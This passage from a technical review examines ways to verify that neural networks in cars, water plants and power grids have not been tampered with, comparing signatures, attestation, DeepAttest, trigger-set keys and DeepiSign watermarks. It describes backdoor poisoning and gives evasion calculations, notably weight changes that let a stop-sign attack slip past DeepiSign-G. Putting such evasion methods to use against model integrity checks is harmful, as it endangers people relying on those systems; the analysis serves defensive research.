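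The regulation links software to an identification number for each set of approval rules the software affects. For each number, the manufacturer must keep an auditable register of the relevant software before and after every update, with version details and "integrity validation data". The manufacturer must also have a process for checking that the software versions on a component match the register, and protect the authenticity and integrity of updates as far as is reasonable. The register would probably need to include a steering network that forms part of an approved system, but not a network that recommends music.

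Integrity validation data can be a hash or a simple checksum. A checksum catches accidental errors, but an intruder can easily construct a changed file that matches it. A manufacturer could therefore use checksums in the register, but would need something stronger, such as signatures, to protect the updates themselves.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a September 2025 proposal to revise the compliance forms for a new "01 series" of amendments, because manufacturers may have to change their update systems to meet the amendments. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard.

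In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued non-binding guidance for industrial plants. They warn that attackers can manipulate models, data and deployment software to bypass safety measures. They advise owners to require information from vendors about the AI in their products, including a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and details of the models' supply chain, such as where vendors host them. An operator could use the bill of materials to identify the expected model file, but would still need a signature or attestation to confirm that the device has loaded it.

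### Where signatures fall short

Anyone who steals the private key can sign a malicious model, and every device will accept it. Suppliers can keep keys in dedicated hardware and require two people to approve each signature, but devices also need a way to check whether a key is still valid. That check is difficult in a plant that runs for decades without an internet connection. Sigstore reduces the need for long-lived keys, but an attacker who takes over an engineer's login could sign in that engineer's name.

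Devices without trusted hardware can check signatures at start-up, but they can't prove that they did so, because an intruder who controls the device can disable the check and send the expected hash. Chen, Poskitt and Sun describe a partial substitute called software attestation, in which the device computes a checksum over its memory within a strict time limit. Hiding a change should take extra time, and the delay should reveal it. Software attestation usually requires access to the firmware, which manufacturers may refuse, although some recent Siemens S7 controllers can compute checksums of their control programs.

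Researchers have also designed attestation for very small devices. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) cites VRASED, which combines hardware and software for remote attestation, and PURE, which lets a device prove that an update, reset or erasure took place. Hardware-based designs could help buyers of new equipment but not owners of controllers already installed. If a watermark check runs on the compromised device, the intruder can fake its result too.

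A start-up check also misses changes made after the model has loaded, such as a flipped bit in memory. Only checks during execution can find these changes.

A cloud host that runs the model for the operator can supply an attestation if it has suitable hardware and is willing to let customers check it. Otherwise the operator has no file to hash and can only query the model. The case for black-box watermarks is strongest in this situation.

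A signature or integrity watermark added at the end of training does not reveal a backdoor already in the approved model. Signing the training data and intermediate versions could narrow down when the attack happened, but someone still has to test the model to find the backdoor.

### DeepAttest: a mark as permission to run

DeepAttest moves the watermark check into trusted hardware. Chen, Fu and colleagues designed it for device makers that want to restrict which networks run on their devices. Customers have to buy a marked network from the device maker, and the device stops any network without the right mark.

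The device maker gives each device a random code of *v* bits and turns every 0 into −1, which gives a list of numbers *b*ᵢ. It then combines secret vectors **u**ᵢ, all at right angles to one another, into a fingerprint for that device:

**f** = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ**u**ᵢ

To embed the fingerprint, the device maker averages a layer's weights into a list **w**, much as Uchida and colleagues do, and fine-tunes the network with an additional penalty:

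*L* = *L*₀ + γ × mean squared error(**f** − **Xw**)

*L*₀ is the loss on the ordinary task, **X** is a secret random table, and γ sets the strength of the mark. The experiments used 31-bit codes for 31 devices, a γ of 0.1 and five passes of fine-tuning. Of the four image classifiers tested, one lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy and the other three improved slightly.

The device runs a check when a network starts, when the operating system reports a change to the network's memory, and whenever a trusted timer goes off. For each check, it pauses the network and copies the marked layer into a protected area of the processor that other programs can't alter. There it computes **Xw**, compares the result with each **u**ᵢ and reads off the code. The network may continue only if every bit of the code is correct.

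Checking after every 100 images added an average of 7.2 per cent to the running time on an Intel processor with protected memory, and 4.4 per cent on a simulated graphics processor. The whole delay occurs during the check, which could cause a problem for a controller with strict deadlines that the average doesn't show. Stopping the network after a failed check may be reasonable for a device maker protecting its sales but dangerous in a running plant.

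The check covers only the marked layers, which made up 10 to 13 per cent of each network's size. The device shuffles the stored weights so that an attacker doesn't know which blocks carry the mark. Chen, Fu and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the blocks are marked, an attacker who inserts material taking up more than 4 per cent of the memory has at most a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. In their largest network, 4 per cent is about 11 MB. A single altered block in a random position would fall outside the marked blocks about 90 per cent of the time. Their noise experiment doesn't test this weakness, because they added noise only to the marked layer.

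*AttestLLM* (2025) spreads the check over large language models by copying *k* randomly chosen layers into protected memory each time. If the model has *M* layers and an attacker has altered *t* of them, the chance of missing them all in one round is

*p* = (*M*−*t* choose *k*) / (*M* choose *k*),

and after *n* independent rounds it is *p*ⁿ. With 32 layers, one of them altered and four checked per round, *p* is 0.875, so the device needs 35 rounds to bring the chance of a miss below 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that any alteration to a checked layer breaks its mark.

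A hash would remove that assumption. Once a layer is in protected memory, the device can hash it and detect a change to any bit, without the network having been retrained to carry a mark. The device maker can also control which networks run without using a watermark, by storing one public key in the protected area and signing every network it wants to allow. If permission should apply to a single machine, the signed file can include that device's serial number. For the four networks in DeepAttest, hashing all the weights every 100 images would take about 0.5 to 3 per cent as many operations as classifying those images. Copying whole networks into protected memory would add more overhead. DeepAttest does reduce the time this takes, but so would hashing random layers in turn. For integrity, then, neither scheme shows an advantage over signed hashes checked in the same hardware.

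### Checking an industrial controller by its commands

Many existing plants can't use any of these hardware methods. Chen, Poskitt and Sun instead built a separate device that predicts what a programmable logic controller should do and raises an alarm if the controller does something else. The neural network runs on this device, and the controller runs ordinary code.

They used the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small purification plant with six controllers, 36 sensors and 30 actuators such as pumps and valves. In one example attack, an intruder changes two values in the code so that the valve for incoming raw water stays closed. The tank then runs low and treatment stops.

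They first translated the six control programs into Python and checked the translations against the real controllers. They changed inputs at random to find which ones affected the commands, then ran the programs offline on thousands of random combinations of those inputs. This let them cover dangerous situations without creating them in the plant. For each controller, they trained a neural network on the results to predict the commands. The finished networks can run on a cheap independent computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, that reads the controller's inputs and commands.

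With 90,000 training examples per controller, the networks predicted every command correctly for five of the six controllers and 99.3 per cent of commands for the sixth. If the device checked once a second, the sixth controller's 0.7 per cent error rate would produce about 25 false alarms an hour. The accuracy was measured on random inputs, so the rate in normal operation could be quite different.

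The method detected all 120 code changes in the attack test. These were all "effective" changes, meaning that they altered the controller's behaviour, and the method can't detect changes that don't. The result is also statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5 per cent for effective changes. Chen, Poskitt and Sun also tested an attacker who knew the checking networks in full and tried to make their predictions match the behaviour of altered code. They concluded that small, inconspicuous changes to the inputs could not do this in practice. But the method won't detect an attacker who feeds plausible false sensor readings to both devices, because the controller will still follow its original code and its response will match the checking device's prediction.

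An operator with a neural network controller could use the same arrangement without training a predictor. A separate computer would verify the signed model, run it on the live inputs and compare its commands with the controller's, allowing for small rounding differences. If someone had added a backdoor to the controller after approval, the commands would diverge when the trigger appeared. The computer would have to compare them before the controller's command reached the equipment, or the alarm might come too late.

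## A key-set check for water-quality and power-grid models

Hoque and colleagues propose a check for models that adjust their weights continuously, so that nobody can approve and sign each version. Instead of a hash, the operator stores a secret set of questions and answers, which the model should keep getting right however often it learns from new data. The operator only has to query the model to check it.

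### Training the keys into the model

The developer first trains a network on sensor data in the usual way to get a model *f*₀. The developer then generates random inputs, gives each a random label, and trains the network on them to get a marked model *f*ᵥ. Some of these inputs become the secret keys. Finally, the operator sends the keys to the deployed model and counts how many answers match the stored labels.

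This is a trigger set, much like the one in DeepSigns, but used to check integrity instead of ownership. Hoque and colleagues select the keys using two sets labelled MI and MA, and their notation leaves room for more than one reading. The labels probably stand for "mismatch" and "match", because Darvish Rouhani and colleagues use functions with those names at the same step. If *x*ᵢ is a random input and *y*ᵢ its label, the selection would then be:

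MI = { *i* : *f*₀(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ }

MA = { *i* : *f*ᵥ(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ }

keys = a random choice of *K* members of MI ∩ MA

A random set of water readings with the randomly assigned label "drinkable" qualifies as a key if the original model classifies the water as undrinkable and the marked model classifies it as drinkable. DeepSigns uses the same two conditions. However, it is unclear from the labels MI and MA which model each condition applies to, and the published results are hard to reconcile with the interpretation above.

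### Two applications

Hoque and colleagues apply the scheme to their drinking-water classifier and their power-grid anomaly detector. The water model's inputs match those of the public Water Potability Dataset. *Comparative analysis of classical machine learning algorithms for binary classification*, by Fartukov, Zborovskaya and Semenova, describes this dataset, which has 3,276 records with nine readings each. Of these records, 1,998 (61 per cent) are labelled "non-potable".

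The test grid has 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. An intruder who replaced the grid model could hide a fault or an attack from the operators. The text gives results for the water model but none for the grid, where random keys could behave quite differently.

Real grid readings obey the laws of electric circuits. Power flowing into a bus has to flow out again, so a random set of readings will almost always be physically impossible. A good anomaly detector should flag it, and the original model *f*₀ probably would. Under the selection rule above, the keys would mostly be impossible readings that the developer has trained the marked model to accept as normal. This training would weaken the detector on the kind of input it is meant to catch, and an intruder who learned the keys could try to hide an attack by using similar readings.

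The water readings pose the opposite problem. Fartukov and colleagues found no correlation above 0.20 between any two readings, so a random combination of moderate values looks much like an ordinary sample. DeepSigns needs regions with little training data, and there may be few of them here. Training a network to give random labels to ordinary-looking samples may make it less accurate on real ones.

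### The published scores

For each key length (presumably the number of keys), Hoque and colleagues report an unmarked model's score on the keys, which should be low, and the accuracy on the water task. Their table contains misprints, so only the figures for 10 and 100 keys are reliable enough to use. The last two rows below are calculated from the first, assuming each key is an independent test.

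| | 10 keys | 100 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked model's score on the keys | 83.99% | 63.01% |
| Accuracy on the water task | 67.12% | 61.06% |
| Chance that an unmarked model gets every key right | 17% | less than 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Lowest pass mark that admits at most 0.1% of unmarked models | none | 78 |

Longer key sets make unmarked models easier to recognise but severely reduce accuracy. With 100 keys, the network is no more accurate on the public data set than a program that ignores the readings and always answers "non-potable", which would be right 61 per cent of the time. The network may be rejecting nearly all water or misclassifying both potable and non-potable samples, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

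The data partly explain the low scores. Fartukov and colleagues tried a decision tree, a random forest and gradient boosting, and none exceeded 61 per cent. The 67.12 per cent that Hoque and colleagues report with 10 keys is therefore respectable, and it suggests that the longer key set made the network lose most of what it had learned.

Hoque and colleagues give the ratio of training data to keys as 1,000 to 1. With 3,276 records, 100 keys would give a ratio of about 33 to 1, and a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would allow only three keys. The developer also has to train the network on more random inputs than end up as keys. If Hoque and colleagues generated twenty times as many, as DeepSigns does, the 100-key network would have had to learn 2,000 random answers alongside roughly 3,000 real records, which could easily explain the loss of accuracy.

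The unmarked model's scores are even stranger. If that model is *f*₀, it should score zero, because the selection rule guarantees that *f*₀ gets every key wrong. Hoque and colleagues may have tested a second network, trained separately on the same data. Since the task has only two answers, each key's label is the opposite of *f*₀'s answer, and the second network would get a key right only when it disagreed with *f*₀. A score of 83.99 per cent would mean that two networks trained for the same job disagreed on about five keys out of six.

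More likely, the selection kept every input the marked model got right, including those the original model also got right. The unmarked model's score would then be the share of keys on which it agrees with the marked one. Two networks trained on the same task often agree, and random labels are easiest to learn when they match the network's existing output. In that case, most of the ten keys would be inputs for which almost any water model gives the same output, so they would hardly help to tell one model from another.

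The scores must also be averages, since one network tested on ten keys can only score a multiple of 10 per cent. Hoque and colleagues would have needed more than a hundred equally weighted runs to get 83.99 per cent. An average doesn't show how much the runs differed, which matters for setting a pass mark.

### Setting a pass mark

With 10 keys, no pass mark is strict enough. An unmarked model that gets each key right with probability 0.8399 gets all ten right with probability

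0.8399¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

An intruder who swapped in an unrelated water model would therefore have about a one in six chance of passing, even if the operator required a perfect score. At the same rate per key, the operator would need 40 keys, all answered correctly, to bring that chance below 0.1 per cent. Repeating the check with the same ten keys doesn't help, because a fixed model gives the same answers every time.

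With 100 keys, the number of matches *M* from an unmarked model follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The operator needs the smallest pass mark *m* for which

P(*M* ≥ *m*) = Σₖ₌ₘ¹⁰⁰ (100 choose *k*) 0.6301ᵏ 0.3699¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.001.

About 0.20 per cent of unmarked models would pass with a pass mark of 77, and about 0.095 per cent with a pass mark of 78, so 78 is the right choice.

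An operator who used the DeepSigns formula would set the pass mark too low. With two classes, the formula's chance rate of 1/*C* is one half, which gives a pass mark of 66. If unmarked models scored 63.01 per cent on average, about 30 per cent of them would reach that mark. The operator has to replace 1/*C* with the measured score, which is well above one half here.

Even a threshold of 78 may be too low if some unmarked models score higher than others. Suppose half of them get 53 per cent of keys right and the other half get 73 per cent. The average would still be 63 per cent, but about 8 per cent of unmarked models would pass. Hoque and colleagues would need to report the spread of unmarked models' scores, or the highest score, to rule this out.

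The pass mark must also be low enough for the genuine model to pass after it has learned from new data. The text doesn't report the marked model's own score on the keys, so we can't tell how far above 78 it starts. If each key had an 85 per cent chance of surviving an authorised update, about 2 per cent of honestly updated models would fail. According to *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024), trigger-set marks often depend on overfitting a small set of examples, and further training can easily override them.

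### What a surviving mark can show

If the keys worked perfectly, every unrelated model would fail the check, and the genuine model would pass it after any amount of further training. A pass would then give the operator good evidence that the deployed model descends from the marked one. The operator would also detect when an intruder had replaced the model with a network trained elsewhere.

An intruder who already has the plant's model has little reason to train a replacement from scratch, because fine-tuning takes less work and keeps the model's normal behaviour intact. The developer designed the mark to survive fine-tuning, so it should survive the intruder's fine-tuning too. The check can't distinguish the intruder's changes from the developer's, because it depends only on the model's outputs for the keys.

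A pass would be informative only if malicious retraining broke the mark more often than authorised retraining did, and nothing in the scheme makes it do so. If one retraining in 100 is malicious and 99 per cent of models pass after either kind, the chance that the last retraining was malicious is still one in 100 after a pass. Even if half of all malicious retrainings broke the mark, and authorised ones still passed 99 per cent of the time, a pass would only lower that chance to about one in 200, while a failure would raise it to about one in three.

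A backdoor could well be less likely than an authorised update to fail the key check. An engineer who adapts the classifier to a new water source wants different answers across a wide range of readings, while an intruder planting a backdoor wants to change the answers for only one rare combination. If the update changed the answers to ten keys and the backdoor changed three, the backdoor would pass under any pass mark that the update met. A careful intruder could also ask the marked model thousands of random questions and include its answers in the retraining data, which would help to preserve the answers to the keys even if the intruder didn't know what the keys were.

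Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out a year earlier, in *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, that persistent ownership marks do not show whether a model has changed. In their experiments, they plant backdoors by ordinary retraining, with 50 passes through the data by default and, in the BadNets attack, a tenth of the examples poisoned. An integrity check for a learning model needs to catch this kind of attack, but Hoque and colleagues report no test on any tampered model.

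Their best reply is that a model that never stops learning has no approved version to compare it with. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, supports part of this, finding that integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards because frequent weight updates leave no stable hash to check against. A quick test of descent is then better than nothing, particularly for an operator who can only query the model. The key set could expose a crude substitution or a mistaken download between more thorough inspections.

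The reply does not justify the broader claim that the scheme monitors integrity while the model keeps learning. *AI Integrity* itself recommends that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. A plant could follow this advice by using a fixed, signed version while a copy learns continuously, and replacing the fixed version once engineers have tested the copy. The deployed model would adapt more slowly, but a drinking-water classifier rarely needs new weights every second.

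The operator could detect smaller changes by recording the model's answer to every key after each authorised update, instead of only checking the total against a pass mark. A model that scored 97 on Monday and 95 on Tuesday, with no update in between, must have changed, even though both scores pass. This wouldn't work for a model that updates itself all day, and it would miss a backdoor that changed none of the answers to the keys.

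A fragile mark makes that approach more sensitive. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) describes a network that gives a recognisable output for a trigger input until somebody retrains it. In an image segmentation test, a single pass of fine-tuning broke the mark but left performance on the task about the same. Since authorised updates also break the mark, a plant's engineers would have to embed a new one after each update and check each alarm against the maintenance record. An alarm with no matching entry would suggest an intruder.

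### Checking the update itself

More recent work looks for evidence about the change between two versions. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) asks whether a deployed model differs from a trusted base model only in ways that a policy allows. If **w** is the approved set of weights and **w′** the new one, the policy might limit:

- the size of the change, ‖**w′** − **w**‖
- its rank, which measures how many independent patterns the change to a table of weights combines
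- the number of weights that differ at all.

Whoever fine-tuned the model supplies a cryptographic proof that the change stays within the limit, without revealing the weights. When the limit is on the size of the change, the work of checking the proof doesn't grow with the number of weights. The paper also proves that without any restriction on the update, the work of checking it grows at least in proportion to the size of the model.

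A limit on how far a retrained model may move from the approved one would give a water plant a clearer answer than the key set, because a model that exceeded the limit would fail even if it gave the expected outputs for the key set. But the limit would restrict only the amount of change, whatever its purpose, so a backdoor that stayed within it would pass. The operator would therefore also need to know who ran the training and on what data.

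*OVIG* (2026) checks the training run. The party doing the training first commits to a record of the run on a blockchain. A verifier then replays the training and compares the gradients, the corrections that each step makes to the weights, with those from the original run. The gradients never match exactly because different processors round differently, so OVIG measures the size of harmless differences in a short early run and treats anything larger as a deviation. The experiments covered language, vision and diffusion models on ten graphics processors. The deviations included skipped data, outdated gradients and training at lower precision than promised.

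This could show that an engineer's update came from the stated data and settings. It requires far more than a few queries, since the verifier needs the data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. For a model as small as a water classifier, an operator could probably replay the whole run. If an intruder had already poisoned the data, the replay would reproduce the poisoned model, so the operator would have to protect the data separately. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping redundant, tamper-proof copies and checking them regularly with hashes. This is practical even for a plant whose model changes every day, because stored sensor records should not change.

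## DeepiSign: a fragile watermark hidden in the weights

A water model that learns every day needs a check that tolerates change, but a car's traffic-sign classifier usually stays the same between updates. Its manufacturer can therefore use a fragile watermark, which breaks when anyone alters the weights. *DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) hides such a watermark in the weights of an image classifier, so the customer can check it with a secret key and needs no separate signature file.

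### Writing and reading the mark

The supplier marks each layer in six steps:

1. Lay out the layer's weights as a flat table. In one layer of ResNet18, a common image classifier, a 3 × 3 × 256 × 512 block of weights becomes a table with 4,608 rows and 256 columns.
2. Apply a wavelet transform, which separates the broad pattern in a series of numbers from the fine detail. Five rounds of splitting produce 32 bands of coefficients. The supplier leaves the 16 bands with the broad pattern alone, because they matter most for rebuilding the weights.
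3. Write a secret text *s*, such as a description of the model's structure, compute its SHA-256 hash *h*, and merge the bits of the two.
4. Use the key, a list of 256 random values, to choose positions among the detail coefficients.
5. Shift the coefficients so that they are all positive, multiply them by 10,000 to get whole numbers, and replace the two lowest bits of each chosen coefficient with two bits of the merged secret.
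6. Reverse the scaling, the transform and the layout to get weights that the network can use.

Replacing the two lowest bits changes a coefficient by at most 3 units in 10,000, or 0.0003.

To check the model, the customer transforms the weights again, uses the key to find the chosen coefficients, and reads out a text and a hash. The model passes if the hash of the text equals the extracted hash. A model not marked with this key would yield more or less random bits, which would pass about once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so the check should detect an intruder replacing the whole model.

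### The 2021 tests

Abuadbba and colleagues watermarked four image classifiers (ResNet18, VGG16, AlexNet and MobileNetV2) and used three image collections (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). Each layer carried 8,192 hidden bits. With two bits per coefficient, ResNet18's accuracy was unchanged to two decimal places on all three collections. With three bits, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.71 to 67.63 per cent. Before any attack, every hidden bit was read back correctly.

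The experimenters then attacked the marked models in three ways. They retrained the models on images with a backdoor trigger, such as a handwritten 0 with a red note that the network learned to classify as a 3. They swapped two output classes, such as "deer" and "dog". They fine-tuned the models at ten times the original learning rate. Between 46 and 63 per cent of the hidden bits were wrong after the backdoor training, and between 54 and 71 per cent were wrong after fine-tuning.

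Random bits would be wrong about 50 per cent of the time, so the retraining had more or less erased the mark. The highest figures, such as 71 per cent, are odd, though, because the share of errors in 8,192 random bits would rarely be more than two percentage points away from 50. They suggest a count over far fewer bits or a systematic shift in the coefficients, but Abuadbba and colleagues don't explain them. The check detects the change either way, because one wrong bit makes the hashes differ.

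Retraining changes nearly every weight, so these tests don't show whether DeepiSign detects small changes. The swap of output classes doesn't show this either, since it left the hidden layers unchanged. DeepiSign detected the swap with an ordinary hash check, because the hash stored in those layers no longer matched a new hash of the output classes. The watermark only stored the reference hash.

### DeepiSign-G and the Walsh–Hadamard transform

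*DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) replaces the wavelets with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which needs only additions and subtractions, apart from a final scaling, and lets the supplier hide bits in any coefficient. It also works on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. The supplier puts all the model's weights in one list and uses the key to shuffle them into blocks of up to 2,048.

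For a block of four weights, (3, 1, 2, 0), the transform computes four sums with different patterns of signs:

3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6

3 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 4

3 + 1 − 2 − 0 = 2

3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0

Applying the same four sums to (6, 4, 2, 0) and dividing by four gives back the original weights. Now suppose someone raises the third weight by *d*. The coefficients become 6 + *d*, 4 + *d*, 2 − *d* and −*d*, so every one of them has moved by *d*, up or down. The supplier can therefore hide bits in only a few coefficients and still detect changes to any weight in the block. (The formula printed in *DeepiSign-G* lacks a minus sign. Without it, all four coefficients would be equal and nobody could recover the weights.)

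In the experiments, about 1 per cent of the coefficients, or roughly 20 in each full block, carried a hidden bit. The software multiplies the coefficients by a power of ten, rounds them to whole numbers, and puts each hidden bit in one of the lowest four bits. The message again ends with its own hash.

Abuadbba and colleagues tried five attacks. The table gives the final result for each, except in the last row, which gives the result for the smallest amount of noise.

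| Attack | Network | Effect on the network | Hidden bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a trigger patch | Face recogniser (VGG Face) | Gave the attacker's chosen identity for 79.80% of faces with the patch | 49.72% |
| Retraining with a trigger sentence | Recurrent classifier of film reviews | Gave the attacker's chosen rating for 99.38% of reviews with the sentence | 49.58% |
| Retraining with two labels swapped | Traffic-sign classifier (ResNet18) | Read 99.26% of stop signs as "80 km/h" | 50.37% |
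| Setting the 512 weights for "stop" to zero | Traffic-sign classifier (ResNet18) | Misclassified stop signs | 4.34% |
| Adding noise to 0.00001% of the weights | ResNet18 | Not reported | 0.0099% |

In the traffic-sign test, the watermark broke early in the attack. After a single batch of retraining with swapped labels, 40.56 per cent of the hidden bits were wrong, although the classifier still did not confuse stop signs with 80 km/h signs and its overall accuracy had fallen only from 98.60 to 98.58 per cent. By the end of the attack, the network read 98.57 per cent of 80 km/h signs as stop signs.

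The check detected all 19 altered models in the published results. Embedding the watermark caused no measured loss of accuracy in the face, review and traffic-sign networks. None of these networks was a controller, so a manufacturer would still have to test a watermarked steering network in a simulator.

The error rates for small changes are close to what the design predicts. A ResNet18 with 11 million weights fills about 5,400 blocks. Setting 512 weights to zero should disturb about 9 per cent of the blocks and flip half the hidden bits in each, giving an error rate of 4.5 per cent. The measured rate was 4.34 per cent. The smallest amount of noise altered only about one weight and damaged about 11 of some 110,000 hidden bits, roughly half of the 20 in one block. The change to that weight was large, though, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1, far larger than most weights in such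 a network.

### What the hash covers

In both versions, the hash covers only the hidden text, so an attacker does not need to forge a hash. If the altered weights still contain the original hidden bits, the text and the hash will still match.

In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) hash the entire model instead. Hiding the hash in the weights changes the weights and therefore their hash, so the customer has to be able to undo the embedding exactly. They presented this work at a conference in October 2020, although *DeepiSign-G* describes the first DeepiSign, from March 2021, as the first fragile watermark of its kind.

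To make this possible, Guan and colleagues take two digits from each of a layer's less important weights and treat them as a whole number. They find the most common number and add one to every larger number, which leaves the next value unused. In each weight that has the most common number, they then store one bit by leaving the number unchanged for a 0 or adding one for a 1. The customer reads the bits, undoes the changes, hashes the restored model and checks the hash against the bits. In tests on five image classifiers, the restored weights matched the originals exactly, and marking reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

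A change anywhere in the model would alter that hash. But anyone who knows how to read and write the mark could still alter the model and embed a new hash. The supplier could prevent this by embedding a digital signature of the model instead. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, and even the smallest layer in Guan and colleagues' tests held 1,296.

### Can a change miss the hidden bits?

Abuadbba and colleagues support DeepiSign's security by calculating that an attacker would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. They also calculate that an example layer has about 8 × 10¹⁹⁴ possible arrangements, although their formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵⁴. No computer could search that many keys or arrangements. These figures measure how hard it is to find the hidden bits, but an operator also needs to know how likely a small change to the weights is to miss them.

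For the first DeepiSign, that chance can be high. The ResNet18 layer described above has 1,179,648 weights. Its 8,192 hidden bits occupy 4,096 coefficients, at two bits each. The wavelet combines four neighbouring values at a time, so after five rounds each coefficient depends on at most 94 weights. Together, the marked coefficients depend on at most

4,096 × 94 ≈ 385,000 weights,

or about a third of the layer. A change to any of the other 795,000 weights leaves the mark intact. Someone who altered a single weight in this layer at random would escape detection at least two times in three.

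DeepiSign-G closes this gap, since every weight affects every coefficient in its block, but it still misses some changes. Suppose someone raises the first weight in the four-weight example from 3 to 19. Each coefficient rises by 16, from 6, 4, 2 and 0 to 22, 20, 18 and 16. Adding 16 to a binary number leaves its last four digits unchanged, and DeepiSign-G hides its bits only in those digits. The hidden bits therefore stay the same, whichever coefficients the key selected. In a full block, altering one weight also moves all the coefficients by the same number of units, up or down. About 1 in 16 random changes will be a multiple of 16 units, and the check will miss them.

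An attacker who knows the scheme could exploit this without knowing the key. *DeepiSign-G* gives an example in which the software multiplies the coefficients by 10⁷. With blocks of 2,048 and the published scaling, moving the coefficients by 16 units takes a weight change of

16 × √2048 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.00007.

Instead of setting the 512 "stop" weights to zero, the attacker could have changed each one by whichever multiple of this step brought it closest to zero. Every weight would then have been within 0.00004 of zero, so the car would still have missed stop signs, but the mark would probably have survived.

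This attack is only a calculation from the published description, and it assumes that the software stores negative numbers in the usual binary form. It could also fail if an altered weight lay in one of the few smaller blocks left over at the end, or if the change altered the power of ten that the weight's block uses. A complete retraining would be harder to disguise, because it would almost certainly change weights in the leftover blocks. Still, the calculation shows why tests against informed attackers matter. The inventors ran none, and in all eight attacks across the two papers, the attacker ignored the watermark when altering the model.

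The key may also be weaker than estimated. The 2024 experiments chose the hiding places using the Mersenne Twister, a random number generator made for simulations rather than security. Abuadbba and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could use a more sophisticated method.

### A mark inside the model or a signature beside it

Abuadbba and colleagues make a mainly practical case for DeepiSign. They point out that a supplier has to distribute a signature with the model, and that the customer has to keep one for every model. They question how the customer could tell whether a model is still sound if someone loses the signature or deliberately removes it. In 2024 they added that signatures may require certificate authorities. They also want the model to contain a record of its history, including its vendor, training data and authorised changes, so that nobody can separate the record from the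 weights.

The device can refuse any model without a valid signature, so a missing signature need not leave the customer in doubt. Signatures don't need secure storage either, because they are public and verification fails if an intruder alters one. The device only has to prevent anyone from replacing the supplier's public key, and the same key can cover every model.

However, every car that checks a hidden mark has to hold the secret key. An intruder who extracts that key from one car can alter the model and embed a new, valid mark, and the altered model would pass the check in every car with the same key. The manufacturer could give each car its own key, but would then have to mark each copy of the model separately and keep a record of every key. As with signatures, an old version of the model would also pass unless the car checked version numbers.

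The supplier can also make a signed model self-contained by storing the signature and the model's history in the same file as the weights. If an intruder deleted the signature and history, the device would reject the model, just as it would if the intruder had erased a watermark.

If an engineer copies the exact weights into a different file format, the original signature no longer matches the new file, but the watermark is still readable. The supplier could get the same benefit by signing a hash of the weights in a fixed order, whatever the format. Anyone who can run DeepiSign's check can also compute that hash, because both methods require access to the weights. DeepiSign therefore can't help a customer who rents a model from a cloud host and can only query it.

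The watermark check might be faster than a SHA-256 hash. Transforming a block of 2,048 weights takes 11 additions or subtractions per weight, while SHA-256 needs roughly 200 operations per weight. But the device also has to shuffle millions of weights in memory, which can be slow, and Abuadbba and colleagues report no running times.

### After an authorised update

If the manufacturer fine-tunes the traffic-sign classifier to recognise a new sign, the first batch of training will probably break the mark, as it did in the experiments. After training, the engineers have to add the update to the hidden history and embed the mark again. They should then test the marked version, because embedding changes the weights slightly. With a signature, they could test the model before signing it, because signing doesn't change the weights.

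The same applies if an installer prunes the model or quantises it (stores each weight with fewer bits). The installer would have to either send the smaller model back to the supplier for marking or hold the secret key, which would let the installer approve any model.

Similarly, a signature on a quantised model shows who signed it, but not that the model is a faithful copy of the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) looks for tampering in quantised language models by measuring how far individual weights have moved. Different software environments produce slightly different versions of the same model, so a checker must allow for some harmless variation. One rule, based on five pairs of known releases, flagged every tampered model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had changed, and raised no false alarm on a further published model. A manufacturer could use a comparison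 like this before signing a quantised model or embedding a new mark in it.

### Other marks in the weights

Some schemes tie the mark more closely to the weights than DeepiSign does. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes NeuNAC, which divides the four-byte weights into groups of 16. NeuNAC computes hash codes from the first three bytes of each weight, combines them with the last bytes, and adjusts the last bytes until the combination carries the mark. If someone alters a weight, the mark in its group should break, so the operator also knows where to look.

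*Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) also tries to restore the altered weights, and reports good recovery when the modification rate is below 20 per cent. *SANAI* (2026) uses hidden parity bits to protect weights against bit flips.

Others have built on Guan and colleagues' reversible approach. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) proposes an integrity check that compares the restored weights with the originals. This requires a trusted reference, and a customer who has one could compare hashes directly. In *Secure Difference Contraction Watermarking for Static Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu, Qin and colleagues designed a watermark that nobody can read correctly without the secret key. They report that it holds more data and disturbs the model less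 than earlier reversible methods.

It is hard to say which of these schemes detects tampering best. Only the inventors of DeepiSign and DeepiSign-G seem to have published tests of them. Abuadbba and colleagues compare the two schemes' computing requirements and capacity but don't run both against the same attacks. Liu and Xu (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification*, still list a unified evaluation protocol and benchmark as future work.

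## Checking a model by its answers alone

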